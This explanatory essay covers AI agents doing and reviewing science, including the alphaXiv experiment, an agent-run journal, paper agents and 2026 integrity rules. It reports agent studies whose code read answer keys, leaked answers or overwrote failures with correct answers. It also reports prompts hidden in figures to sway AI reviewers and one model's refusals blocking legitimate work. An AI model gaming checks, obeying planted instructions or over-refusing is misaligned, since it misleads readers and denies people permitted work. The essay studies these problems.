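The AI reviewer in Agent-Native Research Artifacts recommended accepting most of the packages it read, although all of them contained planted errors. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, alphaXiv ran a much larger test of AI reviewers, in which 936 agents did research on its platform, published it and reviewed one another's work, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*.

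*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a research community in which 35 laboratories chose the topics and supplied the computers and budgets, but their staff had to leave the coding, debugging and editing to AI agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents published 936 studies with code and data. Most of these studies trained or tested small open language models, so another agent could check a result by running the code. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

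Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened, so outsiders can't be sure that the agents always worked alone.

### Who scored the studies

The study compared 202 of the agents' papers with 202 similar preprints by people. Two Gemini models scored the full texts out of 10, with authorship hidden.

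| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The scores show only that the agents' papers looked more rigorous to two models that didn't run any code, though Times Higher Education reported the result as agents producing "more rigorous scientific research than humans". The experiment gives reasons to distrust such judges. The researchers tried 21 set-ups in which a hosted model judged text alone, and all 21 failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled. The agents' lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored about the same as the human ones.

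Among studies of how models can keep learning without forgetting, 90% of 166 papers that people had published at leading conferences introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. The real gap is probably smaller, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody had selected the agents' studies.

### Reading a paper and running its code

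In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as authors, referees and editor. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, about four cents each. The referees read only the manuscripts. When an outage stopped them, the editor agent read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes had found a serious flaw in each. One study's checking program looked up the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

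The ledger would probably not have exposed these flaws. Other agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. But when a script overwrites failures with correct answers, the output files contain those answers too, so a recalculation would agree with the paper.

The journal's referees also reviewed 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions, which stated the problem openly. They caught the flaw in 11 of the drafts and raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. If half of all submissions had an undisclosed flaw, about 52% of such objections (11 of 21) would be to papers that had one, barely better than chance. The editor concluded that referees who see only text "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

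A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The paper's headline conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). An editor who rejected papers for every major criticism would have relied on objections that did not overturn the conclusion about half the time. The referees' comments were more useful as a list of things to test than as grounds for rejection. But a test script can be wrong too. OpenAI's field report found that a faulty check led agents to change correct code, so a person should confirm an overturned result before anyone retracts a paper.

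Running an agent's code does not catch mistakes in how it interprets the results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a training method raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, and an agent tests each version on a separate set of 100 questions. A standard significance test would miss this improvement about 70% of the time, and an agent that then wrote "the method has no effect" would be wrong even if its code had no errors. Some agents also mistook computing faults for findings. One group plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

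The agents often corrected themselves in public. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents withdrew or corrected a total of 32 claims before publication. In the final week, after the journal's editor warned about flawed code, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%. Agents may find it easier than people do to correct themselves because they have no careers to protect, and the community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. We can't tell from the number of corrections what share of the wrong claims the agents caught.

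Other groups have built reruns or mixed panels into their reviews. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer from a different model family reruns a study from its records before the first agent revises the paper. In *No. 036* of a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server that draws its AI reviewers from different model families where possible. A mixed panel reduces shared blind spots, but its members can disagree widely. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 032* that AI reviewers' recommendations on the same papers varied by a factor of six between models.

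### Agent availability sections

Miao and colleagues expect journals to add an "agent availability" section to the data and code sections that many already require. It would state whether and how readers can use the paper through an agent. Authors would then have a reason to release code that runs on other people's data. Authors can also test the conversion of their paper into an agent better than a stranger can, because they know what the correct outputs look like.

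However, authors could meet this requirement with an agent that works only on the tutorial's examples. Some useful agents would combine several related papers, as Miao and colleagues propose, and it is unclear which paper's section would cover them.

A list of required tests would make the section more informative. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, recommends checking whether a paper agent explains the paper clearly, calls the right tools, reproduces the expected results and responds properly to requests outside the method's scope. Paper2Agent's tests mostly cover the first three, but the fourth matters more to a user with new data. Authors could test it by giving the agent datasets that it should reject or question, such as methylation readings from an array that lacks some of the sites Horvath's clock needs.

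### Human review of agents' hypotheses

iXBT reports that Paper2Agent's authors say it does not replace human checking of results. A geneticist might know, for example, that a proposed gene is inactive in the relevant tissue. But the agent in the ADHD analysis wrote reports on 39 loci in two hours. If a geneticist spent a day checking each one, the review would take almost eight working weeks, which is the kind of delay the agent was meant to remove.

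Preprint servers have a similar problem. According to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, arXiv received 26,646 papers in September 2025 and 40,363 a year later. arXiv now limits each author to two papers a month and requires authors to state when they have used AI. These limits protect reviewers' time but also hold back good papers.

Experts can also be wrong about which hypotheses are worth testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two from the literature and his own experience, and Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of the agent's did. Five drugs are too few to show that the agent chooses better, and Google DeepMind selected the example. Still,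 if Peltz had reviewed the agent's list and kept only the drugs he found convincing, he might have discarded the ones that worked.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment to measure how much good tools help people review papers. It split eight participants into two groups of four and asked them to find errors in a paper written by an agent. One group had only the paper and its code, without AI, while the other could question an AI auditor about the code. With groups this small, the experiment could detect only a very large difference. It also can't show whether the specialized auditor is better than an ordinary coding agent, because the first group had no AI at all.

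### Machine-readable papers at eLife

eLife's *Exploring AI’s potential for improving research engagement* describes several attempts by the journal and its partners to break papers into separate claims that software can check. In one prototype, Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Foundation extracted 173 claims from ten neuroscience papers and linked each to its data and code. About 90% of the process was automatic.

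The prototype also records which claims depend on others, so when one fails to reproduce, the software can flag those that depend on it. If Horvath's 2013 article had been in this form and the calibration step for cancer samples had failed, the software would have flagged the claim that most cancers are associated with an increased methylation age. The results for healthy tissue would have stood, since they did not depend on that step.

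This works only if the links are right. In a small pilot with another partner, QED Science, software matched reviewers' comments to claims, and the reviewers marked about 80% of the matches as accurate. If links between claims were equally accurate and their errors independent, a chain of three links would be fully correct only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). A missing link would leave a false claim unflagged, and a spurious one would cast doubt on a sound claim. Authors could correct the links before publication, which fits the view of the team behind OpenEval, another eLife partner, that papers should be machine-readable from the outset.

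### The validation bottleneck

Google DeepMind argues that agents have made hypotheses easy to generate while experiments remain slow and expensive, so testing will increasingly limit the pace of science. Tomašev and colleagues make the same argument using drug development, where the inflation-adjusted cost of each approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Google DeepMind wants governments to fund more laboratory capacity, including automated laboratories, and to open public facilities to researchers who have predictions to test.

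More capacity would help, but the quality of the hypotheses matters just as much. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year. If its own scientists propose 20 and 30% are right, it confirms six. If an agent proposes 2,000 and 5% are right, the list contains 100 correct hypotheses, but testing 20 at random would confirm only one on average. The agent's list is an improvement only if more than six of its top 20 hypotheses are right. Nobody has yet tested the ranking for the ADHD variants. Tomašev and colleagues accept this point and expect better ways of ranking ideas to be very valuable.

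The bottleneck is also less severe in computational work. In the alphaXiv experiment, the decisive test was often a script that an agent could run on data the authors had already deposited. Journals could require such tests now, without waiting for new laboratories.

### What the rules of 2026 require

The most detailed official guidance comes from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which handles misconduct in research funded by the US Public Health Service. ORI published it on 14 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*. The guidance applies ORI's existing definition of misconduct and legal standard to generative AI. Investigators must still show that a researcher intentionally, knowingly or recklessly departed significantly from accepted practice.

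Under the guidance, researchers must identify the generative AI tools they used, explain how they used them, and verify all results, including those from AI-assisted work. Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct* stresses that disclosure does not protect a researcher whose use of AI was unacceptable in her field. Failing to disclose the use of AI to produce or process data may itself be evidence of fabrication or falsification.

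Institutions will find it difficult to decide what counts as accepted practice for paper agents, because no field has had time to settle how much checking is normal. One biologist might accept a tool that passed its tutorial tests, while another would expect a trial on samples with known answers.

Publishers also put the duty on authors, who remain fully accountable for accuracy under the *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026). Springer Nature launched its framework on AI use in September 2026, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature launches framework on use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The accompanying *AI GUIDANCE FOR RESEARCHERS, EDITORS AND REVIEWERS* covers data cleaning and finding patterns in data as well as writing. It objects to AI use that is opaque, produces outputs nobody can verify, or delegates an author's responsibility to AI. A paper agent that keeps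 its code and logs could meet these conditions more easily than a chatbot that only reports an answer.

*AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require every paper to state which AI tools the authors used and for which tasks, including data analysis. The journals don't penalise authors for using AI, but authors must verify its output. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) announced on 2 December that PLOS had also updated its rules.

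Researchers may not know about these rules or may ignore them. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Oxford University Press updated its guidelines after a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use. *Publisher AI Policies Have Changed. Your Disclosure Practices Probably Haven’t* (Nair, 2026) cites an analysis of 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which only 76 disclosed any use of AI. Even if only one in ten of the papers had involved AI, about 99% of those would have failed to disclose it.

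The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) both forbid peer reviewers from using AI on the material they review. One reason is confidentiality, since a reviewer who uploads an unpublished manuscript shares it with an AI company. The ban also stops reviewers from having an agent run a manuscript's code, which was the most effective check in the alphaXiv experiment. A journal could solve this by running the code on its own computers and giving reviewers the log.

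### Who answers for a wrong result

Suppose someone turns Horvath's clock into a paper agent, and its tool replaces any missing site with zero without warning. A company hosts the server. A researcher runs the agent on readings from a newer array, gets ages that are too high, and publishes them.

| Party | Errors this party can best prevent | What the rules above say |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the original paper | Mistakes in the method or the released code | Accountable for the accuracy of their own paper |
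| Converter | Bad defaults and faulty wrappers | No specific duty |
| Host | Outdated or altered versions | No specific duty |
| User | Unsuitable data and unsupported conclusions | Must disclose the tool, verify the results and answer for her own paper |

The publishers assign responsibilities to authors, reviewers and editors, and ORI deals with researchers and their institutions. The converter made the mistake in this example, but neither set of rules covers him unless he is also an author. The user is accountable for the published ages. If she made an honest mistake after reasonable checks, ORI's standard would not treat it as misconduct, but she would still have to correct the paper.

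It is reasonable to hold the user responsible, because she chose the data, drew the conclusion and put her name on it, and she can test the agent on people whose ages she knows. But a paper agent is meant for people who don't want to read the code, so the rules rely most on the person least likely to notice the zeros. An agent availability section would help if it named whoever maintains the server. Authors who listed their own agent there would be vouching for it as part of their paper, while an agent someone else made from the paper would remain that person's work.

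Tomašev and colleagues want the infrastructure for AI research to track accountability and liability between agents and institutions. For a paper agent, a modest version would attach the names of the converter and host, the tool's version and the date to every result. The researcher could then find out who had introduced the zeros and which other users had received wrong ages. If the conversion were anonymous, she would have nobody to ask, as with the anonymous audit of Saez and Zucman.

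### Untrusted servers and altered tools

Anyone who installs a paper agent runs code written partly by strangers and partly by a language model. The evaluations of Paper2Agent, Code2MCP and ToolRosella did not examine whether the servers are secure.

*Knows* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable papers, includes a safety entry for each action that software can take. The entry records whether the action needs an isolated environment, network access or secret keys, and whether it has side effects. This would help a cautious user, but it is only a declaration by whoever wrote it, so the user's own software has to enforce it, for example by blocking network access for a tool declared not to need it.

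A server can also change after someone has tested it. The host may update the code, or the tool may depend on a remote service, such as Google's for the AlphaGenome agent. Rerunning the saved tests before each analysis would catch many changes, but only those that affect the tested inputs. A clean replay with the network switched off would not work for the AlphaGenome agent.

Torres reports cases, collected by Retraction Watch, of instructions hidden in published figures to steer AI reviewers towards a favourable verdict. A paper agent also reads the article, so its builder should make sure it treats the text as information and never as commands. Users also need to know where their data go. Jackson and colleagues describe two disputes in 2026 in which researchers suspected that AI companies had benefited from unpublished work they had shared with a model. The companies deny it, but a researcher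 with confidential data can avoid the risk by running the agent on her own computers.

### Easier use of harmful methods

A paper agent lets people use a method, including a dangerous one, without the skills it used to require. Tomašev and colleagues include protection against malicious use among the aims of their proposals, and discuss biological risks in particular. The evaluations of the three converters did not examine misuse, so they don't show how much a paper agent would help someone who intends harm.

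The size of the risk depends on what was stopping such a person before. If the code was public and installing it was the only obstacle, an agent removes that obstacle, but it helps much less if the method also needs a laboratory, materials or practical experience. Google DeepMind notes that sensitive datasets in areas such as genomics and virology already come with limits on who may use them, and wants similar controls for agents. A host could likewise offer the riskiest tools only to approved users. This would not stop anyone from converting a public repository privately, so authors and journals also have to consider what they release.

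Safeguards in the models themselves can also block legitimate work, as Claude Fable 5.1's refusals on PaperBenchX suggest.

### Losing the skill to judge a method

Google DeepMind warns that agents could "de-skill new generations of scientists" before they develop the judgement to use agents well. It suggests that science students work without agents for some periods, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. Google DeepMind does not measure the effect, and paper agents are too new for long-term evidence.

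The argument is plausible because much of the knowledge needed to judge a method comes from doing the work that a paper agent removes. A student who installs the methylation clock and prepares her own input file will probably discover that some sites are missing from her array. One who types a request may never learn that the clock uses particular sites. But she could use the time she saves to compare several clocks on people of known age, and might learn more about their limits that way.

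The expert analysts mostly followed their AI agent's preferences, which shows that people defer to agents, but the experiment did not test whether the analysts had lost any skill. A better test would randomly assign students to work with or without a paper agent for a few months. Researchers would then give both groups the same flawed analysis to check without an agent, and count how many flaws each group found.
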